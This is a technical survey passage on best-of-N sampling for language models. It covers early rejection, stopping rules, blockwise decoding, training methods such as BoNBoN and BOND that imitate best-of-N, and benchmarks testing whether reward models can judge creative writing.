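Going from 32 samples to 64 adds about 25 times as much inference compute as going from one to two, but improves the answers only half as much. With a flawed reward model, the later doublings help even less and can make the answers worse.

Sun and colleagues measured this at much larger values of $N$, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Best-of-3,840 takes 32 times as much computation as best-of-120, and would have beaten it in 97% of comparisons if the judge had agreed perfectly with the reward model. Its actual length-controlled win rate was 77% with the base model Mistral-7B, but only 54% with Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had already been finetuned.

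### Dropping weak answers part-way

Sun and colleagues' speculative rejection saves computation by abandoning answers that start badly. It begins with far more answers than the GPU has memory to finish. When memory is nearly full, the reward model scores the unfinished answers and the system drops the lowest-scoring fraction, for example half. The rest continue until memory fills again or they are complete.

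Best-of-N can save tokens by dropping low-scoring answers early, because an answer's early score partly predicts its final score. In one example, researchers generated 1,000 answers to a single prompt and scored them after 256 tokens. Dropping every answer whose early score was below the eventual winner's would have saved about 85% of the tokens without changing the result. Nobody knows the winner's early score in advance, so the number of answers to drop is a guess.

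With the base model Llama 3 8B, speculative rejection on one GPU reached a reward that ordinary best-of-N needed 16 to 32 GPUs to match in similar time. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, its answers had a length-controlled win rate of 78% against those from best-of-120. The win rate was 59% with Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose shorter answers gave the method fewer opportunities to drop candidates before they were finished.

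These savings are relative to best-of-N with thousands of samples. Sixteen answers of 500 tokens would not fill an 80-gigabyte GPU, so the published algorithm would drop none of them. A developer could instead drop half of them after 125 tokens, which would reduce the total from 8,000 generated tokens to 5,000 but require some extra scoring. This could discard answers that only become good at the end. The better of the two lost-glove stories depends on its last sentence, "On Sunday there were two," and a reward model scoring only the beginning might well rate it too low to keep.

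### Stopping when an answer is good enough

Generating answers one at a time and stopping at the first good one also reduces computation. If a system could measure exactly how each answer ranks among all the answers the model might give, and stopped at the first one above rank $u$, it would need $1/(1-u)$ answers on average and return one with an average rank of $(1+u)/2$. Matching best-of-N's average rank of $N/(N+1)$ would take an average of $(N+1)/2$ answers, or 8.5 instead of 16 when $N=16$. This cuts computation by almost half, but the user waits for an average of 8.5 answers generated in sequence instead of one parallel batch.

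Real systems have to estimate the ranks from the scores collected so far. The method in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) stops sampling when the expected improvement from one more answer no longer justifies the compute needed to generate it. On 200 chat prompts, with four language models and two reward models, it needed 15% to 35% fewer answers than best-of-N with a fixed $N$ to reach the same quality.

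*BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger saving with a similar rule. Its method used an average of 7.8 answers from Qwen2.5-7B on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 32 for ordinary best-of-N. The win rate was 33.5%, against 36.0% for best-of-32 and 22.5% for a single answer, so the method kept about 80% of the gain with a quarter of the answers. However, much of that saving probably comes from diminishing returns rather than the stopping rule, since a fixed $N$ of 8 already gets 69% of best-of-32's gain in the table above. In a test on mathematics problems, drawing answers in batches of eight made the method 2.85 times as fast as drawing one at a time, but used 65% more memory and raised the average number of answers from 15.8 to 19.4.

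Jacobson and colleagues allow at most two batches. If the best answer in the first batch has rank $u$, another $N$ answers raise the expected rank by

$$\frac{N}{N+1} - u + \frac{u^{N+1}}{N+1}.$$

With $u = 0.9$, eight more answers add 0.032. With $u = 0.99$, they add only 0.0004, so they are rarely worth generating. The system draws a second batch only if this gain outweighs the expected computation and waiting time. It predicts how long the second batch would take from how long the first took, so it stops sooner when the server is busy.

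In simulations with four language models, three reward models and two sets of prompts, this method matched best-of-40 with 10.1% fewer answers when waiting time was ignored. Knowing the true ranks would have raised the saving to 25%, so having to estimate them lost more than half of the possible benefit. When waiting time counted and larger batches took moderately longer, the combined saving in computation and time was 2.6%. It reached 28% when waiting time was weighted heavily and the server was so full that it had to generate the answers one after another.

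Savings are also small when $N$ is already small. In *Interpretable Adaptive Sampling for LLM Test-Time Scaling* (2026), choosing $N$ separately for each mathematics problem used 1.4% to 10.8% fewer samples than a fixed $N$ of 8.

A stopping rule also needs a threshold for an acceptable answer, which ordinary preference pairs don't provide. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, let annotators reject both answers in a pair. Their reward model learns from these rejections to score acceptable answers above zero and unacceptable ones below. The system generates a small batch, stops if the best score is above zero, and otherwise generates another. Using up to two batches of 16 cut the average time by 23%, from 7.98 seconds for best-of-32 to 6.16 seconds. The test used a 270-million-parameter model that wrote positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier in place of the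 annotators. Acceptability is much easier to define for that task than for a short story.

### Selecting block by block

A system can also select among short blocks of an answer. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023), the model writes $K$ possible continuations of, say, 32 tokens. A second network, the prefix scorer, predicts the reward each would lead to once the answer was complete. The system keeps the continuation with the highest predicted reward and repeats the process from there. It can show the user each block as soon as it is chosen, which restores a form of streaming.

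Blockwise selection generates about as many tokens as best-of-N when $K = N$, but it saves tokens by needing a smaller $K$. Selection among whole answers can need exponentially more samples as answers get longer (see the earlier section on KL divergence). *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* shows that selection at each token avoids this in a simplified model where the reward is an average of separate token scores. Blockwise selection can likewise assemble an answer from good pieces, without needing one sample that is good throughout.

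When Mudgal and colleagues rewarded only the length of the answer, blockwise selection with $K = 6$ did about as well as best-of-50. On helpfulness and on summaries, it improved the answers but did not match best-of-N at the same KL divergence. One likely reason is that the prefix scorer ranked only 63% of preference pairs correctly, compared with 71% for the reward model. Blockwise selection did better in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025), which optimised the lowest of several rewards. Selecting among four 16-token blocks at a time already beat best-of-16.

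Smaller blocks need more frequent scoring. In *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (2025), selecting at every token was 2.7 to 4.4 times slower than selecting every four tokens, with no better results. Blockwise selection also loses much of best-of-N's protection against a flawed scorer. With $K = 4$ and 16 blocks, the upper limit on its KL divergence is 10.2, compared with 0.64 for best-of-4, because each block's selection adds to the total.

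### When selection is the cheaper choice

Selection is clearly cheaper for small jobs. At the prices above, 500 stories with best-of-16 cost about a dollar, less than any training run.

Best-of-N can also be cheaper when preferences change often, because a finetuned model has to be retrained after each change. If preferences change every week and retraining costs $1,000, finetuning is cheaper only above 485,000 requests a week. Best-of-N has this advantage only if the scorer is easy to update, for example by giving new instructions to a language model judge. If the developer has to train a new reward model each time, best-of-N has a similar training cost.

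A developer using a closed model may be unable to finetune it. Schweisthal and colleagues give the example of a car manufacturer that wants to use customer feedback to improve an in-car assistant supplied by another company. The manufacturer can request several answers and select among them, but can't change the weights unless the supplier offers finetuning. The price per token then matters much more. At $10 per million generated tokens, sixteen 500-token answers would cost 8 cents per request.

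Selection also has an advantage when users have different preferences. A separate $50 training run for a user who sends ten requests a day would take more than six years to pay for itself. With selection, all users can share one language model and a few scorers, and each user can have their own weights on the scores. Mudgal and colleagues similarly added a length penalty to a helpfulness score, and could change the balance between the two without retraining.

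Developers can also finetune once for what most users want and then select among fewer samples. Mudgal and colleagues found that blockwise selection from a DPO-trained model with $K = 8$ did about as well as selection from the original model with $K = 32$. Training a model to imitate best-of-N's choices, the subject of the next section, also moves computation from each request into a single training run.

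## Can a model be trained to answer as best-of-N would?

A language model can be trained to get much of the benefit of best-of-N while generating only one answer. In published experiments, the trained models came close to best-of-N without matching it. Most of these experiments measured success with reward models rather than human judgments.

### Finetuning on the winners

The simplest method is rejection-sampling finetuning. The developer draws $N$ answers to each training prompt, keeps the one with the highest reward score, and runs ordinary SFT on those answers. RAFT ("reward-ranked finetuning") and the best-of-N cloning in Spangher's benchmark are two versions of this method. According to *RS-DPO* (Khaki, Li and colleagues, 2024), Meta ran several rounds of rejection-sampling finetuning on Llama 2 before PPO.

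Lambert describes choosing the winners either by taking the best answer to each prompt or by taking the highest-scoring answers overall. In his example, with four answers to each of five prompts, the five highest-scoring answers include two to the third prompt and none to the fifth. Choosing per prompt is safer with a Bradley-Terry reward model, because its scores can't be compared between prompts.

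Results vary considerably. Khaki and colleagues finetuned an SFT version of Llama 2 7B on the best of 16 answers. The model's AlpacaEval win rate stayed at 60.2% with prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data, but rose to 71.0% with WebGPT's questions and the same reward model. In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared RAFT with DPO, using a large Google model as judge. On Reddit summaries, RAFT won 54% of comparisons with human-written summaries and DPO won 68%. On dialogue they were nearly equal, at 25% and 24%. In Spangher's benchmark, by contrast, cloning came close to online DPO on summaries but not on dialogue.

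With unlimited data, SFT on the winners would reproduce best-of-N exactly. With limited data it learns slowly, because a winning answer looks much like any other answer. For $N = 8$, best-of-N's KL divergence from the reference model is 1.2, so perfect imitation would reduce the average SFT loss for a whole answer by at most 1.2. If an answer has 100 tokens, each with a loss of about 1, that is a reduction of about 1%. The rest of the loss comes from unpredictable word choices, and a model can lower it on the training set by memorising particular winners. SFT also discards the seven losing answers, which contain information about what to avoid.

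### BoNBoN: learning from the worst answer too

Gui and colleagues saw only marginal improvement from SFT on winners, so their method, BoNBoN, also uses the worst of the $N$ answers. Its loss is a weighted sum,

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_{\text{best}}) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{best}})}{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{worst}})} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{best}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{worst}})} - t_N\right)^2\right].$$

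The squared term asks the model to raise the log-odds of the best answer against the worst by a fixed amount, $t_N$. The right amount follows from the formula for best-of-N's distribution. Best-of-N multiplies an answer's probability by $N F(y)^{N-1}$, so it changes these log-odds by $(N-1)\big(\log F(y_{\text{best}}) - \log F(y_{\text{worst}})\big)$. Averaged over random sets of $N$ answers, this comes to

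$$t_N = (N-1)\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{N-1}\right).$$

$N$ fixes the target, which is 18.15 for $N = 8$, so the developer has no $\beta$ to tune, and training does not push the gap between the two answers past the target. The SFT term rewards a high probability for the winner, which helps keep training from making both answers less probable, as DPO and IPO can. Gui and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.005, which made the two terms contribute about equally.

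The BoNBoN experiments used Pythia-2.8B with $N = 8$. On dialogue, BoNBoN won about 85% of comparisons with the reference model, while real best-of-8 should win 89%. BoNBoN also had a better combination of win rate and KL divergence than DPO, IPO or SFT on the winning answers. The same reward model ranked the training answers and scored the comparisons, so the 85% measures how well the model imitated best-of-8, and people might prefer its answers less often.

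The dialogue experiment used about 107,000 prompts. Drawing and scoring eight answers for each would cost about $116 at the prices and answer lengths in the previous section, so sampling adds little to the cost of training a model this small.

### Best-of-N as an RLHF problem

Reinforcement learning can also imitate best-of-N, if the reward is the logarithm of an answer's rank. Leaving aside repeated answers, best-of-N's distribution is the one that maximises

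$$(N-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log F(y)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

This is the RLHF objective with $\log F(y)$ as the reward and $\beta = 1/(N-1)$, or about 0.07 for $N = 16$. Moving an answer from the 1st percentile to the median raises its reward by 3.9, while moving it from the median to the top adds only 0.7. The objective therefore puts more weight on avoiding bad answers than on finding exceptional ones.

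Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, train a model with PPO on a slightly more exact version that allows for repeated answers. Training minimises the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_N)$ between the trained model and best-of-N's distribution $\pi_N$. Before training, they draw $M$ answers to each prompt from the reference model and score them. They estimate an answer's rank as the fraction of these that score lower. Raising $N$ requires no further samples, because it only changes a number in the objective. In one test with $N = 10$, drawing 32 answers per prompt took ten minutes on one GPU and worked nearly as well as drawing more.

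In the first experiment, the researchers used each method to train several versions of a small GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews. They then selected the models that no other trained model beat on both win rate and KL divergence. Half of these came from variational best-of-N, 42% from DPO, and 4% each from PPO and BoNBoN. When they used average reward instead of win rate, the shares were 50% for variational best-of-N, 33% for PPO, 10% for DPO and 7% for BoNBoN. Best-of-N sampling itself did better than all the trained models.

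The second experiment used Reddit summaries, with $N = 100$ and a larger reward model as judge. Variational best-of-N clearly beat PPO at low sampling temperatures and roughly tied with it at higher ones. Actual best-of-100 sampling beat both at every temperature. For one example post in the paper, the judge scored the summary from the SFT model 3.1, the one from PPO 4.6, the one from variational best-of-N 6.8 and the one from best-of-100 9.2.

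BoNBoN did well in tests by its inventors, Gui's team, and poorly in these tests by Amini's team. Both teams trained Pythia-2.8B on Reddit summaries, but Gui's team imitated best-of-8 and Amini's team imitated best-of-100. Each team also knew its own method best, so it is still unclear which method is better.

### BOND: many rounds of best-of-2

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, combine imitation of the winners with reinforcement learning. Their objective is a weighted average of two KL divergences,

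$$(1-\lambda)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_N \,\|\, \pi_\theta) + \lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_N).$$

Minimising the left-hand term is the same as SFT on the winners. This term penalises the model for leaving out any kind of answer that best-of-N gives, so the model can spread its probability too widely. Amini and colleagues minimise the right-hand term, which penalises answers that best-of-N would rarely give and can make the model collapse onto a few safe ones.

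Sessa and colleagues compared the options on news summaries with $N = 8$. Equal weights reduced both divergences and raised the rank of the model's answers about as much as the right-hand term did alone. SFT on the winners raised the rank less.

Best-of-$N$ with a large $N$ is hard to imitate directly, because small errors in an answer's estimated rank cause large errors in its target probability. If an answer's true rank is 0.95 but the estimate is 0.90, its target probability is too low by a factor of 1.2 for $N = 4$ and by a factor of 30 for $N = 64$.

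BOND avoids this by repeating an easy step. The best of two answers that are each the best of two is the best of four, so ten perfect rounds of imitating best-of-2 would amount to best-of-1,024. The practical version, J-BOND, keeps a second copy of the model called the anchor and repeats these steps:

1. For each prompt, draw one answer from the model in training and two from the anchor.
2. Run an SFT step on the better of the anchor's two answers.
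3. Give the model's own answer a reward of $-\log 16$ if it scores below both of the anchor's answers, and zero otherwise. Apply a reinforcement learning step with this reward and a KL penalty toward the anchor.
4. Move the anchor's weights a small way, such as 2%, toward the model's.

The value $-\log 16$ makes a median answer's average reward equal the logarithm of its rank, 0.5. A median answer loses to both of the anchor's answers a quarter of the time, so its average reward is $-\frac{1}{4}\log 16 = \log 0.5$.

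On Gemma 7B, J-BOND reached a higher reward at a given KL divergence than REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, did with any of four penalty strengths. This was the same reward that the model trained on, so the result doesn't rule out over-optimisation. J-BOND also has no fixed $N$ at which it stops, so its reward and KL divergence keep rising and the developer has to decide when to end the run. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that rewards based on rank are harder to exploit than raw scores.

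### Selected answers as DPO data

DPO can also use selected answers. The developer samples answers from the model, scores them, and trains the model on pairs of a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer. These pairs contain the model's own typical mistakes, whereas a public dataset often contains other models' answers.

Khaki and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt, which gives 120 possible pairs. Their method, RS-DPO, keeps every pair in which the reward model is confident enough, meaning that

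$$\sigma\big((r(y_w) - r(y_l))/\tau\big) > \eta.$$

With $\tau = 1$, the left-hand side is the Bradley-Terry probability that the first answer wins. The four glove stories from the first section, which scored 2.0, 1.1, 0.5 and −0.3, would give one pair at $\eta = 0.85$ and three at $\eta = 0.80$. The table shows AlpacaEval win rates against an older OpenAI model, judged by GPT-4, with a standard error of two to three points.

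| Training method | Anthropic dialogue prompts | WebGPT questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 60.2% | 60.2% |
| SFT on the best of 16 | 60.2% | 71.0% |
| DPO on the dataset's own pairs | 65.3% | 65.6% |
| PPO | 69.2% | 69.8% |
| DPO on the best and worst of 16 | 72.5% | Not reported |
| RS-DPO, $\eta = 0.85$ | 74.2% | 74.9% |
| RS-DPO, $\eta = 0.80$ | 79.7% | 67.6% |

On the dialogue prompts, pairing the best answer with the worst beat the dataset's own pairs by seven points. The further gain from RS-DPO may come mostly from having more data. At $\eta = 0.80$ it trained on about 64,000 dialogue pairs, compared with 10,300 best-and-worst pairs. When the researchers cut RS-DPO to the same number of pairs, at a stricter threshold, it scored 5.37 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 5.34 for best-and-worst pairs. A looser threshold gave worse results on WebGPT's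 questions, so a developer would have to tune the threshold for each dataset.

Liu and colleagues' method, RSO, instead chooses answers that approximate draws from the ideal RLHF distribution. DPO estimates this distribution, and statistically the best data for the estimate are pairs drawn from the distribution itself. RSO samples 64 answers from the SFT model and accepts each with probability $e^{(r - r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's score and $r_{\max}$ is the highest score among the answers not yet accepted. With $\beta = 0.5$, a first pass over the glove stories would accept them with probabilities of 100%, 17%, 5% and 1%. After accepting eight answers, RSO pairs them up, and a reward model labels the winner of each pair. As $\beta$ approaches zero, RSO takes the eight highest-scoring answers. Of four values tested, 0.5 worked best, so some randomness in the selection helped.

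Human raters compared answers from three models side by side, one trained on the dataset's pairs, one on pairs of ordinary SFT samples, and one on RSO's pairs. For Reddit summaries, they chose the RSO model's answer 48% of the time, the dataset-trained model's 21% and the model trained on ordinary samples' 10%. For dialogue, they chose RSO 31% of the time, the dataset's pairs 15% and ordinary samples 22%. Ordinary samples did worse than the dataset's pairs on summaries, although the language model judge had rated them slightly better. This is one of the few human tests of training on selected answers, and it suggests that choosing the samples well matters as much as drawing them from the right model.

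Selection works less well if the model keeps producing similar answers. In each round of online DPO, Bai and colleagues had the model write one new answer per prompt, ranked it with the two answers already in the dataset, and trained on the best and worst of the three. Their method, COPO, adds a bonus for kinds of answers that have rarely appeared. The bonus is inversely proportional to the square root of an estimated count of earlier appearances. After three rounds on Llama 3 8B Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 35.5% with the bonus and 33.2% without it. The plain win rates were nearly equal, at 32.9% with the bonus and 32.2% without it. On Zephyr-7B the bonus helped more, raising the length-controlled rate from 22.2% to 26.9%.

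### Training a model for use with best-of-N

A developer who plans to use best-of-N can train the model to produce a good set of $N$ answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning may make that set worse even as it improves single answers. Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model with GRPO on programming problems. As the model became more confident and less varied, the share of problems it solved on the first attempt rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, but the share it solved at least once in 128 attempts fell from 54.1% to 51.6%.

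Their alternative maximises the expected best score among $k$ answers, known as max@k:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1,\dots,y_k \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\max\{r(y_1), \dots, r(y_k)\}\big].$$

To estimate its gradient, the algorithm draws $n$ answers and considers every subset of size $k$. An answer earns credit for the highest score in each subset that contains it, even if another answer achieved that score. The table applies this to the glove stories with $k = 2$. The two right-hand columns show values with the average subtracted, so training makes a story with a positive value more probable.

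| Story's score | Average best score in its pairs | Training signal, max@2 | Training signal, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.0 | +0.55 | +1.18 |
| 1.1 | 1.4 | −0.05 | +0.28 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | −0.25 | −0.33 |
| −0.3 | 1.2 | −0.25 | −1.13 |

Ordinary training penalizes the worst story much more than the third. Under max@2 the two get the same signal, because best-of-2 would return either one only if it drew nothing better. A style that usually fails but occasionally produces something excellent is therefore more likely to survive training. Most reinforcement learning also reuses a batch of answers for several updates, during which the model drifts from the version that wrote them. Bagirov and colleagues correct for this drift.

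Their method raised max@128 on all five coding benchmarks, which score a program by the fraction of tests it passes. The smallest gain was on CodeContests, from 0.710 to 0.718, and the largest was on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, from 0.619 to 0.710. The average score of a single answer also rose on all five. Earlier methods with the same goal often lowered max@128.

Running tests is a nearly perfect way to judge code, and story writing has no equivalent. With a flawed reward model, max@k training would favour answers that occasionally get a very high score, including those the reward model badly overrates.

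### How developers combine selection and training

Developers have used selection at several points in training. Meta placed rejection-sampling finetuning before PPO in Llama 2. Google used J-BOND as the reinforcement learning stage for several open models in 2024, including Gemma 1.1 and CodeGemma 1.1. Lambert writes that rejection-sampling finetuning can follow instruction finetuning, reinforcement learning from preferences, or reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. He calls it one of the most widely used methods of preference training and one of the least documented. Little has been published about which prompts to use, how to choose the reward model or how to order the stages.

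In the accompanying code, Lambert suggests an easy way to check such a pipeline. One copy of the model is finetuned on the answers with the highest rewards and another on the same number of randomly chosen answers. If the first copy is no better, the reward model or the samples aren't providing a useful signal.

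## Can reward models recognise good creative writing?

Reward models can recognise good creative writing to some extent, mainly when their training data resembles the writing they judge. On other kinds of writing, many do little better than guessing. No program can check a story as it can check code or arithmetic, so both best-of-N and preference training depend heavily on how accurate the judge is.

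### Experts and general readers like different stories

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, compared several datasets in which readers rated texts by people and by language models. Business students favoured the AI text 58% of the time and literature students 23%. Two groups of critics and professional writers favoured it 13% and 2% of the time.

Taste is only part of the explanation, because the groups read different texts. The business students compared a small model's film synopses with those of average writers. One group of experts compared GPT-4's writing with that of the novelist Patricio Pron, and the other compared three models' stories with stories from *The New Yorker*.

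Marco and colleagues also measured 17 features of each text and trained a separate model to predict each reader's choices. The readers fell into two clusters. Sentence complexity, vocabulary and readability mattered more in the mostly lay cluster, while variety of themes, sentence rhythm and changes of mood mattered more in the mostly expert one. The clusters may also partly reflect differences in the texts.

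Literary judgement isn't arbitrary, though. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo et al., 2025) cites research from 1982 in which experts agreed closely when ranking stories and poems. But in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), expert writers learned they had preferred AI text to human text, and many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing. A judge's accuracy therefore always measures its agreement with particular readers.

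### Where the labels come from

LitBench uses votes from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories from prompts. Each of its 2,480 test pairs has two human-written stories for the same prompt, and the one with more votes counts as better. Fein and colleagues required a vote gap of at least 25%, and the winner had to be the newer story, so it couldn't have won just by being online longer. They also removed pairs until longer stories won no more often than shorter ones. Votes still reflect Reddit's tastes, and the winners often had a twist or a joke.

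*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents WritingPreferenceBench, a benchmark first released in October 2025. It has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts written by language models, in genres from poetry to advertising. To try to remove easy clues about which text was better, the researchers discarded texts with serious grammatical or factual errors, and pairs with very different lengths. Eleven trained annotators scored the texts from 0 to 3. A pair qualified only if at least two of its three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least one point.

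*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) introduces the Writing Quality benchmark, which combines five datasets containing 4,729 pairs of texts. Four of the datasets have expert labels. One of these pairs AI-written paragraphs with versions that professional writers edited, and counts the edited version as better. The fifth, which supplies 41% of the pairs, uses votes from the public.

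In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) ask the judge to pick the best of four stories, which is closer to what best-of-N requires. Their benchmark, StoryRMB, has 1,133 sets of stories. In 509 of them, annotators confirmed that the only human-written story was the best. In another 394, four language models proposed the ranking and people checked it. People ranked the remaining 230 themselves, because the models disagreed too much.

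| Benchmark | Chance | Best general language model | Best reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LitBench | 50% | 73% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 78% |
| WritingPreferenceBench, English | 50% | 69% (Doubao-1.5-Pro) | 82% |
| Writing Quality | 50% | 64% (o3) | 74% |
| StoryRMB | 25% | 66% (GPT-4o) | 75% |

The StoryRMB scores are more impressive than they look next to the other scores. A judge that picks the best of four stories 75% of the time must prefer that story to a typical alternative at least 75% of the time, and probably more often.

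The best results on WritingPreferenceBench are far from typical. Across English and Chinese, four standard reward models, which output only a score, averaged 52.7%, and 14 general language models averaged 53.9%. Three generative reward models that reason before judging averaged about 65%. The 81.8% in the paper's abstract is the English result of one of these three, which scored 73.3% in Chinese. The average for standard reward models is slightly uncertain because two of them have almost identical English results in every genre, possibly through a copying error.

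Newer language models did not clearly do better. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested several on 526 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench. GPT-5.2 scored 53% without written criteria and 57% with them, and most of the others scored between 55% and 64%. Many models' verdicts also depended on the order of the texts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its verdict on 62% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order. Its overall accuracy was 58%, which implies about 72% on the pairs where its verdict stayed the same. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any of these judges and may do better.

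### Recognising quality or recognising AI text?

A judge can score well on some of these benchmarks just by telling human writing from AI writing. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, doesn't measure quality, but it scored 100% on a dataset that pairs expert human writing with AI imitations. Chakrabarty and colleagues' reward model scored 99.8% on the same dataset, but 51.0% on public votes between AI answers. It averaged 74% over all five datasets, and 68% without the dataset of AI imitations.

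General language models often have the opposite bias. GPT-4o chose the human text in only 7.5% of the same pairs. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), a language model gave every AI-written story a perfect mark for originality, creativity and several other qualities, while human raters did not. Best-of-N based on such marks would be no better than picking at random, because all the candidates would tie.

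Best-of-N normally chooses among texts by one language model, so recognising human writing is of little use. This weakens the case for StoryReward, the reward model that Xia and colleagues trained on about 100,000 story pairs. In roughly 30,000 of these, the better story was human-written and the worse one was a language model's deliberately flawed rewrite. StoryReward was strong on sets of four stories where the winner was human-written, but lagged when all four came from language models. It also favoured stories whose sentence lengths varied more than those of the benchmark's winners, possibly because it had learned to associate this variation with human writing.

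The wording of the question also affects how models judge stories. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) compares base models with the same models after SFT, DPO and further reinforcement learning. Post-training made the models' own writing more predictable but barely increased their preference for predictable stories. However, when asked which story was "more creative", every trained version failed a basic competence check that the base models passed.

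### Does reasoning help a judge of writing?

LitBench and WritingPreferenceBench seem to disagree about whether reasoning helps reward models judge creative writing. On LitBench, a generative reward model that answered immediately reached about 78% accuracy, but versions trained to write an explanation first reached only 72%. WritingPreferenceBench concludes that judging writing well may require reasoning, because its best reward model reasons and the standard ones scored close to chance.

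The LitBench experiment is the more controlled of the two because it adds explanations to the same kind of judge. The models on WritingPreferenceBench differ in training data and starting model as well as in whether they reason. The scores of standard and reasoning models also overlap. In English, the best standard reward model scored 62.6%, about the same as a reasoning model twice its size.

Differences in how judges learn to reason probably explain much of the conflict. Fein and colleagues trained their judges to imitate GPT-4.1's explanations, but imitating plausible explanations doesn't necessarily teach a model which story readers will prefer. In the earlier experiment by Raychev and colleagues, reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts produced a much more accurate judge than imitation did. *UniCreative* (2026) reports 80.7% accuracy for a trained judge that writes a critique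 first, compared with 73.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 78% for the best standard reward models. The last two figures match those on LitBench.

Training a model to imitate explanations can still help when there are few training pairs. Chakrabarty and colleagues had only 1,000 pairs, and training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to produce explanations with its verdicts raised its accuracy on their benchmark from 58% to 67%. Giving it explanations as input during training, but not during testing, raised accuracy to 70%. Their best model, however, was much smaller and writes no explanations.

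Reasoning has helped less in models that were not trained as judges. On WritingPreferenceBench, general language models' reasoning ability had almost no correlation with their accuracy. OpenAI's o3 scored 48% in English, although it was the best general model on the Writing Quality benchmark. Chen and colleagues found that turning on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode raised its accuracy slightly, from 61.1% to 63.8%.

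### Why a judge can pass one test and fail another

Chakrabarty and colleagues' reward model scored 24.0% on StoryRMB, slightly below chance. It was trained on paragraphs of 150 to 400 words, in which the better version had fewer clichés and less padding. StoryRMB's stories average about 3,000 words and differ in plot and character as well as style. Learning to detect clumsy phrasing may not help a model judge a story's ending.

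The failure also occurs in the other direction. Fein and colleagues' best LitBench model averaged 53% on the Writing Quality datasets. It did well only on the dataset in which people wrote both texts, where it scored 67%. This fits its training, which used only human-written stories. General reward models have a similar problem. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model scored 93% on the original RewardBench, but 60.5% on the Writing Quality benchmark and 31.0% on StoryRMB.

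Xia and colleagues also found that a reward model can learn the wrong thing from good labels. They trained their first model on pairs that ranked a human-written story above an AI-written one, and it scored below 30% on StoryRMB. They suspect it had learned superficial differences in language. They got better results from pairs in which a language model wrote both stories but had seen the human author's version for only one of them.

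A developer planning to use best-of-N should test the reward model on stories written by the model that will generate the candidates and labelled by the intended readers. A high score on a public benchmark is weak evidence that the reward model will choose well if the benchmark's stories are shorter, written by humans, or labelled by people with different tastes.

### How much of best-of-16's gain survives an imperfect judge?

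Suppose that the quality of a model's stories is normally distributed, and that the judge's score is the true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between score and quality. The judge then picks the better of two random stories with probability

$$a = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \rho = \sin\big(\pi(a - \tfrac{1}{2})\big).$$

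A story that scores $z$ standard deviations above average has an expected quality $\rho z$ standard deviations above average, where $\rho$ is the correlation between score and quality. The highest of 16 scores averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so best-of-16 improves expected quality by $1.77\rho$ standard deviations. A perfect judge would improve it by 1.77, so the reward model achieves a fraction $\rho$ of the possible gain, and this fraction is the same for every $N$.

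| Judge's accuracy on pairs | Share of gain kept | Average gain (standard deviations) | Chance of beating a single random story | Samples a perfect judge would need for the same gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 16% | 0.28 | 58% | Fewer than 2 |
| 65% | 45% | 0.80 | 72% | About 3 |
| 78% | 77% | 1.36 | 86% | About 7 |
| 100% | 100% | 1.77 | 94% | 16 |

Standard reward models average 52.7% accuracy on WritingPreferenceBench, and at that accuracy only 8% of the gain from best-of-N sampling remains. A judge with 65% accuracy keeps almost three times as much of the gain as one with 55% accuracy. Drawing more samples is a poor substitute for a better judge, because the 55% judge would need several million samples to match the 65% judge with 16.

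Benchmark accuracy may overstate $a$, because benchmarks leave out close pairs and best-of-N has to choose among many similar candidates. An individual expert preferred the text that scored higher on Chakrabarty and colleagues' ten-point reward scale only 55% of the time when the scores differed by half a point or less, but 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points. Noisy labels can make benchmark accuracy understate $a$. If 10% of a benchmark's labels were wrong at random, a judge that agreed with 78% of them would be right about 85% of the time, and would keep 89% of the gain.

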